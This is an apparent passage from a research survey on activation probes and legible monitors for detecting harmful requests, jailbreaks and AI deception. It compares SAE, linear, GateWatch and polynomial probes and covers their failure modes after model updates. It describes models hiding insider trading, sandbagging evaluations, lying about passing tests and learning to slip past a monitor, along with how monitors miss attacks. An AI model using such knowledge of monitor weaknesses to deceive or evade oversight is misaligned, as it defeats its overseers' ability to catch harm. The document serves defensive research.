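Few of those tasks have much to do with safety. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested probes for harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguised them, and not flag harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request has.

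The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which used different disguises. For example, the training prompts included word-counting questions, while the test prompts included requests for synonyms instead. Learning the wording of particular jailbreaks would therefore not have helped the probes much on the test.

The linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

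Two further experiments help explain the gap. Smith and colleagues continued training the SAE on chat conversations, in case it had seen too few to learn the right features, and this closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept, not just 20 features, but it was still significantly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE must therefore have discarded some of the information the ordinary probe used.

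The comparison may slightly favor the linear probe, because the team had already used SAE features to find and remove some formatting shortcuts from the data. Still, the result agrees with Fomin's experiments on malicious prompts, in which SAE probes also did worse than ordinary probes on datasets left out of training.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what the DeepMind result shows, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not have helped. Marks saw no strong reason to expect a classifier to generalise better just because it depends on a few human concepts, and thought a fairer test would let people choose or exclude features based on their understanding of them. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can detect it and SAE probes can't, that counts against SAEs.

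Someone choosing a monitor today faces the same gap whichever side is right, but whether better SAEs will close it depends on the answer. There is little sign so far that they will. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement in probe performance that was not statistically significant.

### How pooling changed the result

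Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. With enough training data, their SAE probes generally beat linear probes on raw activations. They recommend SAE probes to operators who have the resources to train an SAE but can't spare extra computation when the monitor is running.

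Tillman and Mossing took each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text and trained their probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. The probes in the main comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. If a feature for threats is active early in a text, Tillman and Mossing's probe can still use it, while a last-token probe can use that information only if the model carried it forward. Pooling is less likely to explain the disagreement with DeepMind, because Smith and colleagues also tried taking each feature's highest value and found that it generally worked best.

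This kind of pooling doesn't work for raw activations. A direction that indicates a threat is spread over many numbers in a vector, and each number may peak at a different token. The maxima form a vector that never occurred at any token and may not point in a meaningful direction. When Tillman and Mossing tried it, the raw probe got worse, so they compared an SAE probe that used the whole text with a raw probe that used one token.

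An attention probe would have been a stronger opponent, since it can also find a threat in the middle of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues ran that comparison on a subset of their tasks:

| SAE probe | Best competing probe on raw activations | Tasks the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each feature | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention | 8.7% |

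Better pooling made the SAE probe look much stronger, but more than half of that improvement disappeared once the raw probe had better pooling too. The paper reports 60 tasks, but all three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact values depend on a few tasks. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence for pooling SAE features over the whole text, but it doesn't show that those features beat a well-designed opaque probe.

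The best pooling method also depends on the task and the amount of data. On film reviews, taking the highest value of each SAE feature did worse than using the last token when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing think the model has already summed up the sentiment by the last token, so the other tokens mostly add noise. Their SAE may also have helped. It had more than 500,000 features, and they trained it on 136 billion tokens and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

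On unfamiliar data, their findings are closer to those of other researchers. They trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. In two of these four cases, the SAE probe did worse than the last-token probe that had performed similarly on familiar data. The change of language hurt performance most, as it had for the living-room feature.

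With all the training data, a harassment probe with only ten features was competitive with much larger ones. This is encouraging for legible monitors, because a person could read ten descriptions and their weights in a few minutes.

### Can a few well-chosen features generalise better?

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the DeepMind result. The researchers looked for SAE features that cause a model to refuse harmful requests by changing the values of candidate features and checking whether the model stopped refusing. Seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B appeared in every category of harm they studied.

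They then trained one probe on these features and another on raw activations, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The test contained new plain requests and harmful requests that had been reworded well enough to get past the model's safeguards.

| Model and probe | Plain requests classified correctly | Reworded requests classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw activations | 85% | 52% |
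| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama, raw activations | 97% | 3% |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 66% |

On the reworded requests, the sparse probe scores highest by a wide margin, but the correct answer there seems, unexpectedly, to be "harmless." Yeo and colleagues write that a probe that had isolated refusal should classify these requests as harmless, because the model did not refuse them. A control probe built on random features supports this reading. On Gemma, it got all of the reworded requests right and none of the plain harmful ones, as it would if it called everything harmless.

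If so, the Llama probe on raw activations classified 97% of the successful jailbreaks as harmful, while the sparse probe classified only 34% of them that way. Classifying these jailbreaks as harmful is a failure at predicting refusal, but it is what a misuse monitor should do. The experiment shows that a few features chosen for their effect on the model can track a behaviour across different wordings, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that a legible monitor catches more harm.

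Results are more mixed on whether a model can tell that a question has no answer. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes on 2,000 questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. The best single SAE features were correct about 80% of the time on similar questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on raw activations.

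Neither method was reliable on other kinds of unanswerable question. Some features matched the linear probe on one dataset and beat it on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, but did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several features helped on familiar questions but worked no better than the best single feature on unfamiliar ones.

Heindrich and colleagues also found features that worked well on some of the difficult datasets but had not stood out on the training questions. A developer who chooses features by their training performance could therefore miss the ones that would generalise. This is a problem for legible monitors because a short rule has to leave out nearly all the features.

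### How GateWatch finds a five-gate rule

Spanioli and David's GateWatch is an extreme case of this choice because it reduces a monitor to a logical rule with an average of 3.8 SAE features. The evaluation again uses Gemma-2-9B, on 24 of the benchmark's 113 tasks.

GateWatch first reduces each feature to yes-or-no facts, or bits. A feature "fires" at a token if its value there is above a threshold that comes with the SAE. For each text, GateWatch records whether the feature fired at the last token, whether it fired anywhere, and whether it fired at least twice. With three bits per feature and 16,384 features at each of 42 layers, this produces about two million bits per text.

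To reduce them to a manageable number, GateWatch ranks the bits by how differently they behave in the two classes:

r = |P(bit is 1 given a positive text) − P(bit is 1 given a negative text)|

If a bit is 1 for 70% of spam messages and 10% of ordinary ones, r is 0.6. GateWatch keeps the highest-ranked bits and looks for a rule that combines them. It ranks each bit separately, so it can discard one that is uninformative alone but useful with another.

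A rule consists of gates that each combine two inputs. An AND gate requires both inputs to be true, an OR gate at least one, and an XOR gate exactly one. NOT can negate any input. The most successful method for finding rules was a search program that tries many formulas, keeps improving the promising ones and favours short ones. Spanioli and David also tried training a small network of gates directly. Their third method starts with a logistic regression, uses chip-design software to convert it into an exactly equivalent circuit, and then removes the gates that matter least.

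A monitor can be a logical rule and still be illegible. The chip-design method's circuits averaged 6,157 gates before any were removed, which is too many for anyone to follow, so the main results use a limit of five gates. Each task typically has 924 examples for fitting rules and another 100 for choosing between them.

One of the simplest rules sorts support tickets between a company's IT and human resources departments. Read aloud, it says:

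*Send the ticket to human resources if, at its last token, feature 15919 of layer 9 or feature 11269 of layer 41 fires.*

The layer 9 feature's description covers employment discrimination and related legal terms. The rule, a single OR gate, was right for 72.7% of tickets, compared with 62% for the full SAE probe, which is a weighted sum of many features. But the rule still misdirected about 110 of the 403 test tickets. Many human resources tickets presumably have nothing to do with discrimination, so either the rule misses them or the feature responds to more than its description suggests. An operator can at least see this question and investigate it.

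### What the short rules cost

The table gives the average accuracy on the 24 tasks. The best activation probe is chosen from five kinds, separately for each task, using validation data.

| Classifier | What it can use | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
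| GateWatch, up to five gates | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

GateWatch is a rule with four inputs. At its best, it is 1.17 points behind the full SAE probe and 3.35 points behind the best activation probe. The gap to the SAE probe could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points behind to 1.3 points ahead.

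But GateWatch could use every layer and token, while the other probes could use only one of each. When Spanioli and David restricted it to the same layer and token, it trailed the SAE probe by 7.64 points. They defend the main comparison as one between systems that operators could deploy. That is reasonable, because a rule that needs only four features can practically take them from any layer or token. The comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to legibility, though, because an opaque probe could use more layers and tokens too, and they did not measure how much accuracy it would gain.

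Most of the 7.64-point loss came from making the rule short. The large circuits, which used the same layer and token but had thousands of gates, reached 79.17%. Converting the SAE probe into a large logical circuit therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and cutting the rule down to five gates lowered it by about 5.2 more.

Once the features are chosen, using a logical rule seems to give up almost no accuracy. Spanioli and David gave the bits from each five-gate rule to a logistic regression, a decision tree and two more flexible classifiers. All of them scored between 80.39% and 80.61%, almost the same as the rules. A developer who has already narrowed a monitor to four bits might as well use the readable rule.

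However, four bits can't distinguish many texts. If a harmful message and a harmless one have the same bits, no rule can classify both correctly. In a related experiment on recognising sad tweets, 95% of the examples shared their first eight bits with at least one example of the opposite class. With 128 bits, only 0.2% did, but a rule over 128 bits would usually be far too long to read.

Some of the individual scores are also weaker evidence than they look. On the task of recognising AI-generated text, 98.8% of the test examples belong to one class, so always guessing that class would be about as accurate as GateWatch, which scored 98.84%. On toxicity, one of the tasks closest to safety monitoring, GateWatch beat the SAE probe by four points, but that was a difference of only four texts in a test of 99.

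### Content, relations and deception

The averages combine two kinds of task with very different results. GateWatch's five-gate rules beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 content tasks, such as spam, sentiment and clickbait, where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text. The rules trailed by 5.58 points on 11 relational tasks, where the answer depends on how parts of a text fit together, such as whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a passage answers a question.

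GateWatch's lead on content tasks is less reliable than its deficit on relational ones. Nearly all of the lead comes from three tasks (support tickets, sad tweets and five-star reviews), and on these GateWatch fell behind the SAE probe when limited to the same layer and token. On the other ten content tasks, the lead averages only 0.3 points. Compared with the best activation probe, the full-access rules are about level on content tasks and 7.7 points behind on relational ones.

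The pattern may arise because an SAE feature typically indicates that something is present, such as an offer of a loan. A few such features can identify many spam messages, but knowing which subjects two sentences mention doesn't establish whether one follows from the other. An earlier version of the rule for whether a passage answers a question used five features, whose descriptions concerned scientific processes, intellectual property, activism, emergencies and punctuation. None of these describes a match between a question and an answer, so a person can read the rule without learning why it works.

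A rule based on legible features can miss deception because whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the model believes it. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests passed. The report is honest if they did and a lie if the agent knows they failed. Features for software testing and success could be active in both cases, and a rule that uses only those features would then be unable to distinguish them.

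Of the 24 tasks, the closest to lie detection is identifying false answers to questions. The five-gate rule classified 72 of 99 cases correctly and the SAE probe 86, the rule's largest deficit on any task. The sample is small and a false answer is not necessarily a lie, but a monitor for lies would also have to compare a statement with something else the model represents.

A model might internally compare its output with what it represents as true, and have a feature that is active whenever the two conflict. Detecting lies would then be a content task, and a rule with one feature might be enough. The DeepMind experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because no single SAE feature captured harmful intent even though a linear probe detected it easily. On present evidence, short rules are more promising for detecting phishing or spam than for detecting deception.

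### A polynomial between the two

A developer who doesn't want to give up accuracy can instead make an opaque probe somewhat easier to inspect. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, proposed the truncated polynomial classifier, which adds products of activations to a linear probe:

s = b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here z is the average activation vector of a prompt. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The next term covers pairs of numbers in z, so that two of them can count as evidence of harm together even if neither does separately. Later terms do the same for groups of three, four and five. To keep the number of weights manageable, the classifier builds them from a much smaller set of learned values.

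Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, freeze it, then train the terms for pairs of activations, and continue the same way with higher-order terms. An operator can therefore stop after any term and still have a working monitor. In a cascade, easy prompts need only the linear part, and uncertain ones go on to the later terms. On Gemma-3-27B, with suitable settings, the cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using little more computation than a linear probe.

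They tested the design on a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

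The polynomial beat the neural network on all four models, by less than one point each time. A simpler probe that uses only pairs scored within 0.1 points of the polynomial on Gemma and slightly above it on Llama. By these scores, an operator loses no accuracy by choosing the polynomial over an opaque neural network.

In return, the operator gets an exact account of the calculation. The polynomial with single numbers and pairs gave a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb a score of 18.11, which is clearly harmful. Oldfield and colleagues could calculate how much each pair added to that score. One of the largest contributions was 0.005, from number 4,830 paired with number 2,483.

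This explanation is faithful because it is part of the calculation that produced the score, but it is of little use to a reviewer because there are more than ten million such pairs and none of the numbers has a name. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations "lack obvious legibility to humans" and suggest building polynomials on SAE features instead. That would give the inputs names, but the monitor might then lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, as SAE probes do.

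### From points of accuracy to missed attacks

An operator can't use the published scores to convert GateWatch's 3.35-point deficit into a number of missed attacks. A monitor in use has to keep false alarms very rare, as the earlier example of a million exchanges showed, and accuracy is a poor guide to how it performs under that condition.

Balanced accuracy has the same limitation. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless texts follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmful texts follow another of the same width, centred d standard deviations higher. Its best possible balanced accuracy and the share of attacks it catches at a false positive rate of 0.1% are then

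balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

share caught = Φ(d − 3.09)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first two monitors in the table follow this pattern, with balanced accuracies chosen to match the average scores of the best activation probe and GateWatch. The third is different. It gives half of the attacks a higher score than any harmless text, and it can't tell the other half from harmless texts at all.

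| Hypothetical monitor | Best balanced accuracy | Attacks caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, d = 1.98 | 83.8% | 13% |
| Bell curves, d = 1.72 | 80.5% | 9% |
| Certain about half of the attacks | 75% | 50% |

The monitors in the first two rows differ by about three points in balanced accuracy, but the weaker one catches roughly a third fewer attacks. The third monitor has the lowest balanced accuracy but catches by far the most attacks. At a low false positive rate, a monitor catches only the attacks that score higher than almost every harmless text. Balanced accuracy is an average over both classes and doesn't measure how many attacks score that high. A legible monitor could therefore miss many more attacks than the published accuracies suggest, or it could miss no more than a less legible one.

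A short rule is also harder to adjust than a probe. An operator who gets too many false alarms from a probe can raise its threshold, but a GateWatch rule outputs only yes or no. If it flags 4% of harmless texts, the operator has to add a condition or find another rule. Choosing a rule for a false positive rate of 0.1% would take thousands of harmless examples, but Spanioli and David compared rules by plain accuracy on 100 examples of both classes.

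GateWatch's accuracy figures come from fixed sets of texts, most of which have nothing to do with misuse. Tests on live traffic and on AI agents are left to future work. One experiment did run 1,000 rules at once alongside Gemma, which kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. But most of those rules were synthetic, with features substituted at random to measure the computing load. The experiment therefore shows that an operator could run many short rules with little slowdown, but not how much harm they would catch.

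## Finding and repairing a monitor's failures

A legible monitor that catches slightly less harm could be the better choice if people can find and fix its mistakes more easily. A test shows which examples a monitor gets wrong, but often not why. Someone who can read the monitor's rule might also notice a mistake that no test has exposed.

### Faults that SAE probes exposed

Kantamneni and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this, although their SAE probes were no more accurate than ordinary ones. When they examined the features that best predicted the labels, a few revealed faults in the datasets.

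In one dataset, a single feature distinguished texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82, yet it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The probes read only the last token, so they could do well by detecting this difference. An ordinary test would not have exposed the shortcut, because the test texts came from the same source and had the same difference in endings. In another dataset, the best feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responded to strings of numbers.

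A third case involved wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of English sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature fired on ungrammatical sentences, and when the researchers read the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels, many of those labelled "grammatical" were ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check, so the language models were probably wrong about some sentences, but the labelling problem was real.

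Ordinary probes could have found these faults too. A logistic regression on raw activations picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. To find the punctuation shortcut, the researchers ran another logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored punctuation highest.

This shows that people can diagnose an opaque probe, but not that they would have thought to do so, because the researchers already knew what to look for when they examined the ordinary probes. The researchers also point out that an ordinary probe has only one overall direction to inspect. A shortcut that contributes a tenth of the probe's score may never appear among the highest-scoring texts, but it would have its own entry in an SAE probe's list of features.

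The SAE feature was also useful on CoLA, though more for checking labels than for replacing the probe. On the sentences whose labels the vote contradicted, it was right more often than a probe with 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression. A likely reason is that the SAE had never seen the labels, so the feature could not have learned their errors. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate against the vote on all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse than the others where the original labels were right.

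Feature descriptions can also mislead. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An engineer who removed features with irrelevant descriptions would have deleted it.

### Diagnosing a probe nobody can read

Researchers had ways of checking what a probe has learned long before SAEs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, cite a warning from John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019 that high accuracy doesn't prove that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels correspond to nothing in the model,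 so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its high accuracy is mostly evidence that it can memorise. However, selectivity, the gap between these two scores, doesn't expose shortcuts. If every harmful example in a dataset is formatted as an email, a probe that detects emails will have high selectivity, because it will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

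Researchers can find shortcuts by using contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in the suspected shortcut but not in the label, or the reverse. They can also read the highest-scoring examples from a large body of text, as in the punctuation case, or test the probe on data from a new source. *Caught in the Act* (2025) also checks deception probes by removing the direction a probe has found, training a new probe on what remains, and counting how many times this can be repeated. If many different directions predict the label, researchers have less reason to assume that the first one represents deception.

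*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary probes with classifiers deliberately trained on features that merely accompany a concept. Many of the ordinary probes were highly accurate but relied heavily on such features.

### What Apollo's deception probes detected

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a set of linear probes that later researchers have examined closely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known one was trained. The Apollo researchers inserted factual statements, such as one about the blue whale, into a model's reply, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to distinguish the two situations using the model's activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each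 statement so that the probe would respond to the model's intent rather than to whether the statement turned out to be true.

The probe worked well on much more complicated deception, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. But it sometimes flagged honest replies, and later tests showed that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

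In *Position*, a paper on the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) investigated these false alarms using replies that sound deceptive but mislead nobody. In some tests, the model was sarcastic, played a game in which the user had asked for only wrong answers, or spoke as a medieval peasant who didn't know the truth. In others, it translated a deceptive line or recited one as an actor would. Two of Apollo's probes often had high false positive rates on these replies. Apollo's researchers had acknowledged that their probes can respond to deception as a topic.

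von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the specific shortcuts behind such errors. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. The models also answered as ordinary assistants, which gave the researchers a true and a false answer to each question.

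In the easier test, each answer followed the instruction that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's instruction. A third test separated telling the truth from following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones.

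| Probe | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction | True answer disobeys, false answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's first probe ranked the true answer as more honest in only 17% of the comparisons in the last column. It seems to have partly learned to detect disobedience. In its training data, a true statement obeyed an instruction to be honest and disobeyed an instruction to deceive, so disobedience predicted the label. Leaving out the last five tokens makes this shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. An engineer could have suspected the shortcut by thinking carefully about the training data, without being able to read the probe.

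The repair did not require a readable rule either. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. They labelled each answer by whether it was true, so obeying the prompt no longer coincided with honesty. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training data was designed to remove that shortcut. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is better evidence that the repair worked, because it had not trained on any of them.

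This kind of method finds only the shortcuts someone thinks to test. On a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three of the team's shortcut tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction. It must have relied on some other shortcut, which von Klinski and colleagues haven't identified. A list of named features is most useful here because it can suggest an explanation nobody had considered, as the punctuation feature did.

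The two teams also disagree about what counts as an error. Gupta and colleagues treat a medieval peasant's false statement as honest, so a probe that flags it has raised a false alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statement as a lie that the probe should flag, because the model would answer correctly when speaking as an assistant. A probe that does well on one test will tend to do badly on the other. An operator has to choose a definition, and a readable rule would at least show which one was chosen.

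### Choosing what a probe should rely on

Natarajan and colleagues responded to the failures by changing the instructions used in training. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the set of facts accounted for less than 3% each. On a test of lies told under pressure, replacing Apollo's wording with one about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

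Across ten datasets, Apollo's wording averaged 0.689. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose the wordings after seeing the test results. A single wording chosen on separate data averaged 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues advise operators to decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. That is sensible, though an operator may not know which kind a model will attempt.

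Yoo and Skapars tested whether readable descriptions can help choose a better probe before it fails. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a probe on Apollo's role-playing examples and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 when a model reported on its insider trading and 0.606 when a model deliberately underperformed. Probes trained directly on those tests did much better, so the activations contained enough information for a better probe.

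They then split the training activations into 100 principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to matter in other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice and trained a new probe on those alone.

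| Test | Original probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Using the descriptions closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second, without any labelled examples from the new settings. The 19 components with the most variation did much worse, so the improvement didn't come simply from using fewer components. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily also failed to transfer, which suggests it had relied on details specific to its training examples.

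This is direct evidence that reading a monitor's parts can improve it, although it comes from one model and one training set. A language model did the reading, so the results don't show whether people would choose as well as it did. The second result also shows that a plausible description can leave out a lot, since three quarters of the possible improvement was still missing.

### Monitors that go stale

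Many failures in operation have little to do with the content of a monitor's rule. For example, an operator may update the language model without updating the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of two small models, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run.

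Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, reduced it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and nearly 14% of the probes ended up below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most and those for refusal least.

The relevant information was usually still in the activations. A probe retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal to a different direction. Duan could often correct this without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and learning a formula that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. By Duan's criteria, this repaired all 111 stale probes that needed repair in a targeted test.

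Reading a legible monitor's rule would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the rule raises an alarm when a "home address" feature and a "publish online" feature both fire. The rule would be the same after the update even if the first feature had stopped responding to addresses. Once the problem was noticed, the feature names would help an engineer find the cause, because the engineer could try a few addresses and see which feature no longer works. This advantage is plausible but untested, since Duan tested only ordinary linear probes.

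### Thresholds that stop holding

Updating a model can also make a monitor's threshold unreliable while barely changing how well the monitor ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying models with later public versions. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the failure.

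A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a threshold T is

share flagged = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of these prompts. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15% of them. Scores on harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking of harmful against harmless prompts doesn't change, and neither does AUROC. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. The new mean and spread accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the cases for which Shire and Kim had registered predictions beforehand.

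The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons. In another, it fell to less than half, but the probe's detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. A drop in detection is more dangerous because users complain when a monitor blocks harmless requests, but nobody may notice when it stops catching harmful ones.

An operator can restore the false positive rate simply by keeping 1,000 harmless prompts, running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. The new threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the worst case above, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold. Converting the new activations into the old ones, as Duan did, was less reliable at restoring the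 false positive rate. With one way of fitting the conversion, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

A legible rule would not have revealed this failure either. GAVEL's elements and GateWatch's features all have their own thresholds, and an update could shift the values those thresholds depend on. To detect the failure, an engineer would have to count alarms on stored prompts, which works just as well for an opaque monitor. With a legible monitor, the engineer could also count how often each feature fires and find the one that had changed.

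### Small numerical differences

Running the same model on different settings can also change its activations slightly, because the way a computer rounds numbers can depend on the number format and on how many prompts it processes at once. Khatri (2026) tested how much this affects probes for spam and film-review sentiment in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

Rounding differences mostly left the probe's verdicts unchanged. When a probe read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed, and changes in one direction balanced those in the other. Verdicts on the model's own output changed more often because rounding sometimes led the model to choose a different word, after which the rest of the reply could differ too. In one common number format, changing only the number of prompts processed together gave a quarter of the replies a different word at the twentieth position. The probe's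 verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the words had diverged, compared with at most 0.15% where they still matched.

Most of these changes therefore happened because the probe was given a different text, not because of a flaw in the probe. A reviewer could not have predicted them from a readable rule, and such a rule would produce them too if one of its features was close to a threshold. If a reviewer reruns a flagged exchange and gets no alarm, a readable rule could still help by showing which feature had barely passed its threshold. Khatri's result gives little reason to worry about probes in general, though the share of changed verdicts could differ for a safety monitor with a much stricter threshold.

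### Good scores without a usable alarm

Gao's agent monitor failed for different reasons. It ranked cases well but caught none of the 38 unsafe ones at its chosen threshold. Gao distinguishes three problems that a good AUROC can hide: there may be too few independent harmless cases to set a threshold, the monitor may not separate harmful cases from the highest-scoring harmless ones, or the cases used to set the threshold may differ from those encountered in use.

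The first problem occurred in a second experiment, with agents that use websites. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. By Gao's formula, an operator needs 29 to be 95% confident of a false positive rate below 10%, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold. If it had set one, the monitor would have raised no alarms and appeared to have a false positive rate of zero.

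A readable rule would not have revealed these problems, because it doesn't show how many harmless cases were collected or how often its conditions occur in ordinary traffic. It could have helped with a related problem in Gao's first monitor, which had to predict whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction. Every case contained such an instruction, so if the monitor's rule had been "the tool's output contains an instruction", a reader would have seen immediately that it couldn't distinguish agents that obey from agents that don't. Nobody knows whether the monitor relied on anything like this, because it was an opaque probe.

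### Deception without trusted labels

Engineers can repair a stale probe or a bad threshold by testing the monitor on reliably labelled examples, but they have very few such examples for strategic deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To label a reply as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think this is difficult to determine for current models, and that in the worst case there may be no definite answer.

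One difficulty is that a model can behave deceptively without planning to, as a stick insect does when it fools predators. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the model adapts to what the monitor is likely to believe.

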